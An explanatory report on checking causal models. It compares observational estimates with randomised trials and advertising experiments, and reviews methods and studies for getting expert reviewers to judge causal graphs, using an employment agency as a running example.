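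Predicting the result of a trial that is still running removes this problem. The RCT-DUPLICATE team registered predictions for seven such trials. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2026) compares these predictions with the six results available so far.

| Trial | Subject | Prediction | Trial result (95% interval) | Prediction inside the interval? |
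|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | Diabetes | 0.91 | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) | Yes |
| SOUL | Diabetes | 0.85 | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) | Yes |
| SEPRA | Diabetes | 1.30 | 1.16 (0.89–1.51) | Yes |
| PRONOUNCE | Prostate cancer | 1.35 | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) | Yes |
| GRADE | Diabetes | 1.01 | 0.79 (0.72–0.88) | No |
| COBRRA-VTE | Blood clots | 0.67 | 0.44 (0.31–0.63) | No |

Four of the six predictions agreed with the trials, which is close to the earlier rate of 66%. SOUL is the most impressive success because the estimate was 0.54 before adjustment. PRONOUNCE ended early, and its interval is so wide that almost any prediction would have agreed with it. The prediction for COBRRA-VTE favoured the right drug but got the size of the effect wrong. The team had classed that study as a close copy of the trial, so copying the design well doesn't guarantee the right number.

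### Advertising on Facebook

Online advertising provides much larger experiments and much richer data. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 experiments at Facebook to test the methods that advertisers use when they have no experiment. In half of the experiments, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

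One possible explanation was that the methods were too simple or the data too limited. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, therefore repeated the comparison with 663 experiments, using machine learning models and over 5,000 characteristics of each user, including age, interests, recent activity and Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond to the advertisement.

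In each experiment, Facebook randomly chose some users who would never see the advertisement. The others could see it, and in the typical experiment 77% of them did. Comparing the two random groups gives the true effect. To imitate an advertiser without an experiment, the researchers discarded the group that could not see the advertisement. Among the remaining users, they compared those who saw it with those who happened not to, adjusting for the recorded characteristics.

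They measured the effect as lift, the percentage by which the advertisement increased the number of people who took some action. The median lifts were as follows.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching on the probability of seeing the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
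| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

In about four out of five cases, both adjustment methods came closer to the experiment's result than a plain comparison of users who did and did not see the advertisement. But in about three quarters of cases, even the better method differed from the experiment by more than chance would explain.

Gordon and colleagues attribute this more to the data than to the models. People who spend more time online see more advertisements and also buy more. Facebook then chooses which advertisements to show through an automatic auction, based partly on how likely each user is to respond. The details of each auction affect who sees what, but platforms typically don't store them. The 5,000 characteristics therefore left out part of what determined who saw the advertisements.

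The drug studies probably did better because their researchers chose questions where the databases recorded the main confounders, and mostly compared people who had all just started one drug or another. The number of recorded variables matters less than whether they include the reasons for the treatment decision. An organisation whose software assigns people to a programme can help later reviewers by storing the information the software used for each assignment.

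Gordon and colleagues point out that an inaccurate estimate doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Suppose 1,000 of the people who saw an advertisement would have bought the product anyway. A true lift of 5% means 50 extra sales, while an estimate of 24% implies 240. An advertiser who needs 100 extra sales to cover the cost would lose money by trusting the estimate, but one who needs only 20 would make the right choice with either number.

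### Hormone replacement therapy

The best-known conflict between observational studies and a trial concerns hormone replacement therapy for menopausal symptoms. Many observational studies had found much less heart disease among women who took hormones than among women who did not. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a 1998 analysis of these studies put the relative risk at 0.66 for the combination of oestrogen and progestin. US prescriptions had more than doubled between 1982 and 1992, to 31.7 million, partly because doctors expected such benefits.

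The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned over 16,000 women to the combined therapy or a placebo. It stopped this part of the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.29, meaning the rate was 29% higher with the therapy, whereas the earlier studies had suggested it would be about a third lower.

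One explanation is that the observational studies started following women too late. *Point*, a commentary on this kind of study, explains that the therapy raises the risk of a heart attack mainly in the first years. The observational studies recruited women who were already taking hormones, most of whom had passed that period. In an invented example, 10 in 1,000 users have a heart attack in the first year and 4 in each later year, compared with 5 every year among non-users. A trial that follows both groups for three years from the first dose finds 18 heart attacks against 15, an increase of 20%. A study that recruits users after their first year finds 4 against 5 each year, a decrease of 20%. When researchers grouped the women in the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative by how long they had used hormones, the results for heart disease were consistent with those of the real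 trial.

Another explanation is that the therapy affects different women differently. Most women in the trial started it long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already higher. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, describes later analyses suggesting that women closer to menopause may have a different risk. If so, the trial's result was correct for its participants but need not apply to a woman of 50.

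Neither explanation involves a confounder that the experts forgot to list. They could have examined every arrow in a graph of hormones and heart disease without asking when the women had started treatment. That question is about how women were selected into the data, and writing down the target trial would have led the experts to ask it.

### What agreement can and cannot show

Agreement with an experiment is evidence for the analysis as a whole, including the graph, the measurements and the statistical method. It doesn't confirm any single arrow, because errors can cancel out. Suppose caseworkers favoured motivated people, which raises the agency's estimate by 6 points, and the records count people who never attended as participants, which lowers it by 6 points. The estimate would match the result of a lottery. If the agency then corrected its attendance records, the estimate would be 6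 points too high.

Disagreement is just as hard to trace to one assumption. It could come from a missing confounder, a difference between the two questions, or chance, and Wang and Schneeweiss say these are difficult to separate.

Agreement on one question is also only limited evidence of agreement on the next. Wang and Schneeweiss propose a procedure in which researchers first reproduce an existing trial, then use the same data and method on a related question, and finally check how the new answer would change if it contained a similar error. For example, researchers might start with a trial of a blood thinner after hip replacement, then study the drug after knee replacement. The hip trial found a hazard ratio of 0.25 and the databases gave 0.17. A crude correction would multiply the database estimate for knee patients by 0.25/0.17, or about 1.5. Their method also allows for the precision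 of each study, and the gap in the hip data could be chance. The correction assumes that the error is about the same for both operations, which they call an "untestable assumption". This assumption is easier to defend when moving from hips to knees than when moving to a different comparison drug in patients who have already had a clot.

For the same reason, the employment agency can't take 66% or 79% as the probability that its own estimate is right. Researchers can make these comparisons only where a trial exists, and trials are most common for questions that are easy to test that way. The 2026 review left out educational, financial and behavioural programmes, and 99 of its 106 pairs concerned drugs.

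### When to run an experiment instead of arguing

An experiment can be small if the competing graphs predict very different results, such as the agency's +10 and −5 points. If the agency gave places to 200 of 400 jobseekers by lot, the observed difference would fall on the correct side of the midpoint, +2.5, about 95% of the time. Measuring the effect precisely takes more people. To have an 80% chance of showing that a true effect of 10 points exceeds the 5 points that justify the cost, the agency would need about 1,000 people in each group.

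A lottery is easiest to justify when there are too few places for everyone, because someone has to miss out anyway. It also helps if the outcome appears within months and a wrong decision can be reversed. If caseworkers object to leaving urgent cases to chance, the agency can draw lots only among the cases the caseworkers are undecided about, though the result will then apply only to those cases.

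The same method can check a model that is already making decisions. If software assigns 10,000 jobseekers a year, the agency can choose 400 of them at random, assign them by lot instead, and compare the effect among them with the one the model predicts. It should repeat this every year, because an experiment measures the effect only under the conditions in which it took place. Facebook's experiments are similar. They typically keep the advertisement from a random 10% of users, who see the runner-up in the auction instead, which costs Facebook little. Gordon and colleagues also suggest running experiments on only some campaigns and using the results to predict the effects of the rest.

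Many organisations don't experiment even when they could. Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) list three reasons advertisers avoid experiments: technical limits, perceived expense and the belief that observational methods are enough. Their later results undermine that belief, at least for advertising.

Some experiments would be unethical or impractical. Researchers can't withhold a treatment known to work from people who urgently need it, or expose people to something they expect to be harmful. Trials are expensive when outcomes are rare or late; the hormone trial, for example, enrolled 16,000 women. Recruitment can also fail, which is why PRONOUNCE ended early and the two COBRRA trials ran years late.

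A lottery among individuals also can't show whether participants merely take jobs from other jobseekers. To find out, the agency would have to draw lots among whole districts, which requires many districts and much more money.

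## Which assumptions should reviewers be asked about first?

When an experiment is impossible, the employment agency has to rely on reviewers, whose time is limited. A graph with 20 variables has 190 pairs of variables. At two minutes a pair, checking them all takes over six hours, and few people will think as hard about the last pair as about the first. Several research groups have therefore written programs that choose which questions to ask, and in what order.

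### Correcting the graph or correcting the effect

The best order for asking about assumptions depends on the purpose of the review. Graph error is the number of arrows that someone would have to add, remove or reverse to reach the true graph. Effect error is the gap between one action's estimated effect and its true effect.

Suppose one version of the agency's graph has a single mistake, the direction of the arrow between search effort and the programme. Another has ten mistakes, all among things that happen after people find work, such as pay, commuting time and later health. The first version has the smaller graph error, but its estimate is off by 15 points, while the second version's estimate is correct. An agency deciding whether to continue the programme therefore needs the second graph, even though a scientist who wants to understand the whole labour market would prefer the first.

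*Quantifying a Causal Effect from a CPDAG with Targeted Exogenous Causal Knowledge* (Hadj Ali, Le Biannic and Wuillemin, 2024) works out which questions matter for one effect when the data don't settle the direction of some arrows. Its reasoning applies to the example with quiet and busy offices. Suppose caseload and search effort are related among all jobseekers, but not among people with the same programme status. This pattern alone doesn't settle the direction of any arrow.

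If a caseworker confirms that caseload affected enrolment, however, the programme must have affected search effort. Otherwise, arrows from caseload and search effort would both point to the programme, and the two would be independent overall, but they are associated in the records. By the same argument, the programme must affect employment, so the plain comparison is right and the effect is −5 points. This estimate is the same whether search effort affects employment or the other way round, so reviewers need to be asked about that direction only if someone wants the complete graph.

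The caseworker settled the direction of the arrow between the programme and search effort without knowing anything about search effort. This is useful when nobody can answer the decisive question directly. But if the caseworker had said that enrolment affected caseload, the direction of the other arrow would have stayed open. Hadj Ali and colleagues therefore rank the relevant questions by how much their answers are likely to settle, and report that this greatly reduced the number of questions in simulations. Their method assumes that the independence tests made no mistakes. One wrong answer can also cause further errors, since a mistake about caseload would make the other arrow wrong too.

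### Asking about the arrow that moves the estimate most

*Press ECCS to Doubt (Your Causal Graph)* (Markakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes ECCS (Exposing Critical Causal Structures), a program designed to reduce error in estimated effects while asking as few questions as possible.

1. The user supplies the data, the action, the outcome and a draft graph, with a list of arrows that are already settled and a list of arrows that are impossible.
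2. The program tries out changes to the graph and recalculates the effect for each.
3. It suggests the change that would move the estimate furthest.
4. The user accepts or rejects the suggestion, updates the graph and the two lists, and starts another round.

Because nobody knows the correct effect, the program proposes the change that would move the estimate most. Accepting it moves the estimate a long way in the right direction, while rejecting it rules out a wide range of possible effects.

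Treating search effort as a mediator instead of a confounder changes the agency's estimate by 15 points. If adjusting for age changed it by only half a point, reviewers using ECCS would be asked about search effort first.

Markakis and colleagues tried three ways of finding the next question and compared each with questions chosen at random.

| Strategy | Changes it tries | Effect error compared with random questions | Time per round |
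|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEdit | Every change to one arrow | 61% lower | 10.4 seconds |
| HeuristicEdit | Sequences of changes | 9% lower | 114.9 seconds |
| AdjSetEdit | Adding one variable to the adjustment set or taking one out | 61% lower | 1.1 seconds |

SingleEdit can get stuck when no single edit has an effect. Suppose age is in the records but the draft graph has no arrows from it. Adding an arrow from age to enrolment or from age to employment changes nothing by itself, because age is a confounder only if both arrows are present. AdjSetEdit avoids this by first checking what would happen if the analyst adjusted for age, then working out which arrows would justify doing so.

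After ten judgements with AdjSetEdit, the estimated effect was off by 17% of its true value on average, and the graph was still about 18 changes away from the true one. If the true effect were 10 points, an error of that size would give an agency an estimate of about 8 or 12. With a threshold of 5 points, the agency would still make the right decision, but the same graph would be a poor guide to almost any other question.

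Markakis and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. They used randomly generated graphs, whose variables have no meaning, so no person could have answered the questions and the answers had to come from the known true graph. They leave tests on real data to future work.

ECCS cannot account for the chance that an answer is wrong, although the user can revise the lists later. Mistakes also distort the estimate more because users review the most influential arrows first. If a caseworker gives the wrong answer about search effort, the estimate is off by 15 points and ECCS lists the arrow as settled.

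### Asking about the pair on which candidate graphs disagree

An arrow can have a large influence on the estimate without being in doubt. Reversing the arrow between the programme and employment would change the estimated effect to zero, but nobody believes that finding work makes people enrol. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) ranks questions by doubt rather than influence. The method starts with a large set of candidate graphs from a discovery program, 500 in one test, and gives each a probability. The expert sees one pair of variables at a time and chooses between an arrow one way, an arrow the other way and no direct arrow.

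An answer doesn't add or delete an arrow. It raises the probability of the graphs that agree with it and lowers the probability of the others. Suppose the confounder graph and the mediator graph are equally likely, and experts give the right answer 80% of the time and each of the two wrong answers 10% of the time. A caseworker says that search effort influenced enrolment. The confounder graph now has a probability of

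0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%

If a second caseworker agrees, the probability rises to about 98%. If the second caseworker says that the programme changed search effort, it goes back to 50%. (Bonilla and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which experts recognise strong effects more reliably than weak ones.)

To choose the next pair, the program calculates how much it can expect to learn from the answer:

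expected gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the true graph were known

The second term is the uncertainty that comes from the expert's own unreliability, which the question can't remove. With the same 80% expert, asking about a pair on which two equally likely graphs disagree has an expected gain of 0.45 bits. For comparison, a perfectly reliable answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds provides one bit. If 90% of the probability is on graphs with an arrow and 10% on graphs without one, the expected gain is 0.18 bits. If all the graphs agree, the gain is zero and there is no reason to ask.

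The calculation treats answers as independent, given the true graph. So two caseworkers who learned the same wrong account from the same manual would raise the probability to 98%, just as two who had seen the assignments themselves would. Bonilla and colleagues acknowledge that real experts' errors may be correlated.

Two caseworkers who disagree could also both be right, if one office selected people by search effort and another did not. Björkman, Loria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* that earlier methods of questioning experts assumed one causal graph for everybody, and they propose questions for populations in which different groups have different graphs. A simpler precaution is to record which office each answer refers to.

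Bonilla and colleagues tested their method on simulated graphs with 20 variables, on the signalling proteins that the permutation test also used, and on 50 human genes. It generally reduced uncertainty and graph error faster than asking random questions. For the 11 proteins, 40 questions removed about 14 errors from the graph, but asking about every pair would have taken only 55. With the genes, which form 1,225 pairs, results got slightly worse after the first few answers, but after 100 the method clearly outperformed the alternatives.

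All the answers came from a computer that consulted a reference graph and sometimes made mistakes. In some tests these simulated experts made errors the method wasn't designed for, for example by favouring one direction or being much less reliable than assumed, and the method still did as well as the alternatives or better. The method assumes that experts' answers contain some information about the truth, which would not hold if a whole profession shared a misconception.

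The agency could rank the arrows by multiplying the probability that each one is wrong by how much the estimate would change if it were. If there is a 30% chance that the search effort arrow points the wrong way, the product is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points. For age, even a 50% chance of error gives only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points. The chance that finding work causes enrolment is practically zero, so that question comes last. The probabilities will be rough guesses, but they only need to be good enough to put the questions in a sensible order.

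### Letting the data raise the questions

In *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, Ankan and Textor (2025) use independence tests to decide what to ask the expert. The program looks for pairs of variables where the data suggest that the graph is missing an arrow or has an unnecessary one. The analyst can remove an unnecessary arrow, and the expert says which way a missing arrow should point. The program also ranks missing arrows by how much adding them would improve the graph's fit to the data.

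In simulations, this method began to beat discovery from data alone once the expert got an arrow's direction right two times out of three. That is a low standard for a graph used to make a decision. An error rate of one in three would reverse about ten of the 29 arrows in a typical published graph. Later tests may not reveal such an error either, because a reversed arrow often fits the data equally well. For the same reason, an agency that started from a finished graph of the original 800 jobseekers would get no question about search effort. Ankan and Textor also built an interface for human experts, but their proof of concept used a language model as the expert.

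Disagreement between discovery programs can also identify questions for reviewers. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, run eight programs on the same data and combine their votes on each arrow. An expert is consulted when only a minority of the programs find a connection, or when the programs disagree about its direction. The expert can reject a proposed connection or choose its direction, but cannot add one that none of the programs found.

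The simulated expert was right about directions 90% of the time and about whether a connection existed 70% of the time. It also accepted a direct arrow when the true effect was only indirect, a mistake real experts could easily make. With this expert, the graph was most accurate overall after one or two questions per variable, or 20 to 40 for a graph with 20 variables. With unlimited questions, the final graph contained more of the true arrows but also more false ones.

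Tench and Demeester measured graph error and a form of effect error, which counts the pairs of variables for which the graph would give the wrong effect. Their method had significantly lower graph error than an older way of combining programs in all 28 settings with clean data. Its effect error was significantly lower in only 17 of those settings, or 22 under the worst-case assumption about arrows left without a direction.

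The number of questions can be a misleading measure of the expert's work. In a test with a simulated expert that never made a mistake, *Iterative Causal Discovery* (Uehara, 2026) recovers all 46 arrows of a 37-variable graph with 27 questions. The expert first names the variables that have the most direct effects on others, then answers 26 questions by listing everything that one variable directly affects. Each of these answers requires considering 36 other variables, so the 26 answers contain 936 judgements, more than the 666 pairs of variables in the graph.

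### Letting experts guide the tests but not overrule them

The safest way to use a fallible expert may be to let their judgment affect only the order in which a discovery program runs its tests. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Guess2Graph, that uses the expert's initial guess of the whole graph in this way.

The program starts with a connection between every pair of variables and removes a connection when a test finds the pair independent, possibly with other variables held fixed. The remaining connections determine which variables the program holds fixed in later tests, so the order of the tests can affect the result when data are scarce. Guess2Graph first tests the pairs that the expert believes are unconnected. If the expert is right, the program removes false connections early and runs fewer tests on the true ones, so it has fewer chances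 to remove a true connection by accident.

Hiremath and colleagues prove that, under the usual assumptions of causal discovery, the result is correct with enough data however wrong the expert is, because only a statistical test can remove a connection. For one version of the method, they also prove that an expert who is right more than half the time improves the expected result on small samples. In an experiment with 100 observations of the signalling proteins, that version's accuracy score rose by more than 30 percentage points as a simulated expert improved from guessing at random to being nearly always right. With experts worse than chance, the score fell by about 8%. None of the experiments used human experts, though one used a language model's guess.

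This safety also prevents the program from using knowledge that only experts have. A caseworker who remembers that jobseekers' search effort came before enrolment could settle the choice between +10 and −5 points. Guess2Graph would use the caseworker's account to schedule its tests, but no test on the original records can distinguish the two graphs, so the choice would remain open. The method suits connections that data can test, such as the one between caseload and search effort.

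### The variable that nobody listed

All these schemes choose which pairs of listed variables to ask about. If motivation were a hidden confounder, as in the earlier example, reviewers could answer every question about the recorded variables correctly and the agency would still estimate the effect incorrectly. Bonilla and colleagues state that their method doesn't explicitly model hidden confounders, and the guarantee for Guess2Graph assumes that the list contains every common cause.

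Some programs can point to where a variable may be missing. For each arrow that the data can't settle, Uehara's program adds a label with the reason and the question an expert would have to answer. One of the labels means that a hidden common cause is likely, which may help a reviewer decide where to look but doesn't identify the missing variable. *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* (2023) uses expert answers to improve a type of graph that can represent hidden common causes, and tests the method with simulated people and language models.

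Before showing reviewers any pairs, the agency can ask them what else influenced who got a place, and which of those things also help people find work. An open question like this takes little effort and can reveal more. The experts in the workshop on online consultation named confounders that the literature search had missed. Reviewers should answer separately before they discuss the list, so that the first suggestion doesn't limit what the others think of.

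The form for the pairs also needs a fourth answer, that something else affects both. For example, caseworkers may think that the intake questionnaire score and enrolment don't affect each other, but that people who trust the agency tend to score higher and to enrol. With only three answers, they would have to choose "no arrow", and the agency wouldn't hear about trust.

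## How well do people judge causal models?

The programs that choose questions for reviewers are useful only if reviewers can answer well, but researchers have tested these programs almost entirely with simulated experts. Studies of real people have measured whether participants understand causal graphs, agree with each other and make better decisions with a graph, but they provide less evidence about whether people can find a wrong assumption.

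### Understanding what a graph assumes

In 2019, Barnard-Mayers, Childs and colleagues surveyed epidemiologists and other medical researchers for *Assessing Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices towards Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*. They received 400 responses through Twitter and 39 through a professional society, and based their main results on the Twitter group. More than two thirds of that group had formal training in causal graphs.

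On one question, half the respondents correctly answered that leaving out an arrow between two variables is a stronger assumption than drawing one.

| Answer | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| Not drawing an arrow (right) | 58% | 35% |
| Drawing an arrow (wrong) | 34% | 38% |
| Don't know | 9% | 27% |

Among people who chose one of the two arrow answers, 63% of those with training were right, compared with 48% of those without, about what guessing would produce. People with training answered "don't know" far less often, but a third of them still gave the wrong answer. Whether they had learned on a graduate course, in a workshop or online made no apparent difference. The survey can't show that training caused the difference between the groups, because people who seek training may already know more. In the small society group, people without training did better.

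Most respondents said they felt comfortable using causal graphs to choose adjustment sets and evaluate studies, whether or not they had training. An organisation that recruits reviewers should therefore give them a short test instead of asking how confident they are.

Writing such a test is difficult, however. In another question, respondents saw two graphs of post-traumatic stress disorder and suicide, both with measurement error, and chose which would allow researchers to estimate the effect correctly. About 62% chose the intended answer, with almost no difference between people with and without training. Barnard-Mayers and colleagues had based the questions on years of teaching the subject, but after the survey they learned that the intended graph also needed a strong extra assumption. They concluded that neither answer was exactly right.

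About 60% of respondents used causal graphs in their research at least sometimes. Only a fifth of these users built their graphs systematically, through literature reviews or expert consensus. The others relied on informal reading and conversation, or reused a published graph. The difficulty respondents mentioned most often was choosing which arrows to omit.

People who answer a Twitter survey about causal graphs are probably more interested in them than most researchers are, so the results may be too favourable. The results also concern knowledge of the notation, which an analyst needs to turn caseworkers' answers into a graph, but caseworkers can answer plainly worded questions without it.

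### 146 teams estimate the effect of one policy

Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested how much researchers agree when they study the same question with the same data. They asked 146 teams to use a national survey to estimate how a US immigration programme, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, affected full-time employment. From 2012, the programme gave work permits to some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children. Each team did the task three times.

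In the first round, teams chose their own methods. In the second, the organisers specified which people to count as eligible and which to compare them with. In the third, they also supplied data they had already cleaned. The results leave out one team that misunderstood the task.

| | Free choice | Shared research design | Shared design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the middle half of estimates, with more weight on precise ones | 3.1 points | 4.0 points | 2.4 points |
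| Middle half, counting all teams equally | 1.4 to 5.1 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.1 to 5.8 |
| Median, counting all teams equally | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Lowest and highest estimate | −5 and +66 | −39 and +85 | −81 and +65 |
| Estimates that were statistically significant | 78% | 60% | 64% |

The estimates spread out slightly under the shared design, which was supposed to bring them closer together. Huntington-Klein and Portner attribute this largely to teams that did not follow the instructions exactly. Some used "16 or younger" where the rule for age at arrival was "under 16". Four teams selected non-veterans instead of veterans, probably because they misread a code in the survey data. The paper reports that 20–25% of teams matched the definition exactly, though its breakdown by field adds up to 47 of 145, or 32%. Teams that matched it tended to get estimates like those of the third round, while the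 others stayed closer to those of the first.

Supplying cleaned data in the third round gave the narrowest spread of estimates, but the narrowing was not statistically significant. Closer estimates don't necessarily mean more agreement about what to do. If approval required the programme to raise full-time employment by at least 5 points, just over a quarter of teams would have approved it in the first round and about half in the third, when the median estimate was almost exactly at the threshold.

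The teams also chose very different variables to adjust for, with 333 different sets across 435 submissions. Huntington-Klein and Portner found that these choices had little effect on the estimates, but they don't expect this to hold for other questions. The teams' backgrounds and experience did not explain the differences in estimates either. Teams also did not consistently produce high or low estimates, because a team's estimate in one round did little to predict its estimate in the next.

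The experiment did not collect causal graphs from teams, so it can't show how much they disagreed about causes. It does show how much can go wrong after people agree on a design. If the employment agency's reviewers approve a graph and a programmer then miscodes who took part, the estimate will be wrong even if every arrow in the graph is right. Reviewers should also check a sample of records against the written definitions.

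Nobody knows the programme's true effect, so the experiment measures agreement between teams rather than accuracy. If the organisers had made a mistake when they cleaned the data, all the teams would have shared it in the third round.

### Two ecologists draw different graphs

Analysts can see how much a result depends on the causal graph only if they keep everything else the same. *From open science to credible science*, by Dee, Kimmel and colleagues, does this with data from an experiment in a dry grassland in New Mexico. Shelters had kept 66% of the growing-season rain off some plots for more than seven years. The researchers wanted to know how much of the resulting loss of plant growth came from drier soil. Two of them, both experts on the subject, each drew a causal graph.

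One graph implied adjusting for the vegetation and soil as they were before the experiment, and the other for yearly rainfall, temperature and the earlier vegetation cover. The resulting models led to nearly the same conclusion. The total loss of growth hardly differed, as expected, because the experimenters had assigned the shelters at random. They had not randomised soil moisture, so its share of the loss did depend on the graph. That share was about 2% of the total under one graph and about 1% in the opposite direction under the other, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

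The two estimates could still share an error. Both experts had drawn soil properties as confounders, but the researchers lacked data on some of them. Dee and colleagues note that soil microbes could help the soil hold water while also slowing plant growth. If so, the microbes could have hidden a real effect of soil moisture in both analyses.

This was a demonstration with two experts, so it doesn't reveal how often experts disagree. A study that measured this would need to allow for chance. Suppose two people each draw 29 arrows among 12 variables, the size of a typical published graph. Each connects 29 of the 66 pairs, or 44%. If both chose pairs at random, they would agree on whether a pair is connected in

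0.44² + 0.56² ≈ 51% of cases.

If two reviewers agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 51% agreement, their agreement beyond chance is therefore (80 − 51) / (100 − 51), or about 59% of the maximum possible. Even this figure is a poor measure of how much their disagreements affect the decision. The ecologists' graphs differed in many places but gave the same answer. The two original jobseeker graphs differ only in the direction of one arrow, yet one gives +10 points and the other −5.

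Dee and colleagues interpret the difference between their experts as real scientific uncertainty, not as a mistake by either expert. That is reasonable when both can defend their arrows. It doesn't fit the teams that selected non-veterans, because the instructions showed that they were wrong. An agency can distinguish uncertainty from mistakes by asking reviewers for their reasons. If one caseworker says the office ignored search effort and another says the office used it to rank people, the agency can check the assignment rules. It needs to keep both graphs only if the rules don't show who is right.

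### Does a causal diagram improve decisions?

People who act on a model's advice may also see its causal graph. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this helps online participants without special training. In one experiment, 1,718 participants advised a new student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. They could recommend a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends or watching less television. The researchers counted the healthy diet as correct. Some participants saw only the question, while others also saw a causal diagram or a text with the same information.

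In another experiment, participants advised a man with type 2 diabetes who was about to meet friends at a fast food restaurant. The best answer combined a chicken salad with a bike ride, because it addressed both diet and exercise.

| Question | Participants | Correct without a diagram | Correct with a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding weight gain | General public | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Controlling diabetes | People without diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
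| Controlling diabetes | People with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% (8 of 13) | 50.0% (5 of 10) |

On the weight question, the diagram raised the share of wrong answers from 11% to 20%. The text had a similar effect, so the drawing itself was probably not the problem. On the diabetes question, the diagram helped people who did not have the disease. Zheng and colleagues found both results again when they repeated the experiments with new participants. The diagram also made people less confident about weight and more confident about diabetes.

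The researchers suggest that people find it hard to combine a diagram with what they already believe about a familiar subject. The results for people with diabetes fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because there were only 23 of them and the drop could easily be due to chance. Comparing the weight and diabetes results also means comparing answers to two different questions.

The diagram's lack of numbers may have contributed, since it marked arrows with a plus or minus sign but did not give the size of any effect. The share of participants who chose the weekend walk rose from 9.1% to 14.5%. Exercise does affect weight, but half an hour a week is very little. A diagram without effect sizes could make a weak action look as good as a strong one, so people who use a causal graph to choose an action should also see the estimated effects.

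*Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up with 337 people that asked four questions about weight, retirement savings and diabetes. Participants were right 61.6% of the time without extra information, 53.5% with a text and 50.1% with a diagram. They also explained their reasoning, and those who relied entirely on their own knowledge or entirely on the information provided did best. Those whose beliefs partly matched the information had more trouble. This is only a correlation, since nobody told participants which approach to take.

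In these experiments, an answer counted as correct if it followed from the researchers' model. In one question, a man with high blood pressure wanted to reduce his risk of diabetes, and the correct answer was to take blood pressure medication. Participants who chose something else because they doubted this would reduce the risk were marked wrong, but a reviewer's job is to raise that kind of doubt. A high score may therefore reflect a willingness to accept whatever the diagram contains, and people who score low aren't necessarily bad at reviewing models.

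The amount of detail in a diagram also affects how well people decide. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, took a complex diagram of the causes of obesity and extracted small diagrams, each containing only the causes relevant to one decision. People made better decisions with the small diagrams than with the complex one or with none. Highlighting the relevant part of the complex diagram also helped, but adding even a little irrelevant information to a small diagram made decisions worse. Participants who sought the most complex information did worse than others, so asking people how much detail they want is not a good way to choose a diagram.

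A small diagram is a poor basis for review, however, because it leaves out variables and arrows that someone might need to question. A jobseeker deciding whether to take the course may need only two or three arrows, but a reviewer needs the whole graph, including the variables that the agency did not record. Similarly, over half of the survey respondents considered the most complicated of three graphs best for designing a study but preferred the simpler ones for presenting results.

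### What tests of software tools measure

Developers have built interactive tools to make causal models easier to understand. In one, *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021), users change a variable in a graph and watch the predicted outcome change. Three machine learning researchers built a model with the tool while thinking aloud. They called it comprehensive but asked for warnings so that the public would not take every arrow as universally true.

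The researchers then tested a simplified version on 18 people with no machine learning experience. Participants also used SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each variable contributes to a prediction. A typical task was to lower a house's predicted price to fit a budget with as few changes as possible.

The study measured understanding by how often participants changed variables that could not affect the result. Suppose road access affects house prices only through property tax. Once a user has fixed the property tax, changing road access does nothing to the price, and the graph shows this by fading the arrows into property tax. Participants made an average of 3.0 such changes with the graph, 47% fewer than the 5.7 they made with SHAP. They also rated the graph higher for understanding and ease of use. But they did not complete the tasks significantly faster or with significantly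 fewer changes overall, and they did not trust the graph more.

Participants learned to read the causal model, but the experiment does not show that they could judge it, because both tools used the same model and the tasks took it as given. If the arrow from property tax to price had been wrong, participants could have followed it just as easily and might have rated their understanding just as highly.

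*D-BIAS* (2022) reports similar kinds of evidence for a tool that uses causal models to find and reduce bias in algorithms. Each participant used D-BIAS and an existing tool in random order. None had a background in algorithmic fairness, but all completed the five tasks with D-BIAS. They also answered questions about trust, ease of use and whether they or the system deserved credit or blame for the result. People who feel responsible for a correction may make it more carefully, but neither that feeling nor a completed task shows that the correction was right.

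### Do reviewers find wrong assumptions?

The experiment with 146 teams also tested peer review. After each round, the organisers randomly assigned two thirds of the researchers to review each other's work in pairs. Each researcher received their partner's description of the analysis and a short write-up, and wrote a review as if for a journal. Both could then revise their own work. The reviews did not bring the estimates closer together or have any other consistent effect.

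Many of the mistakes were probably visible to reviewers. An earlier version of the paper relied on the teams' own descriptions, which departed from the instructions about as often as their code did. But authors did not have to revise, and most didn't, so the result can't show whether reviewers overlooked the mistakes or authors ignored the comments. An organisation that wants review to change its models should require a written answer to every objection.

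To find out how well reviewers detect errors, researchers would have to give them causal graphs that were used for real decisions and contain some assumptions known to be false. The researchers could reverse an arrow, remove a confounder or add a mediator to the adjustment set. They should leave some graphs unchanged, because reviewers who know that every graph contains an error will keep looking until they find something to object to.

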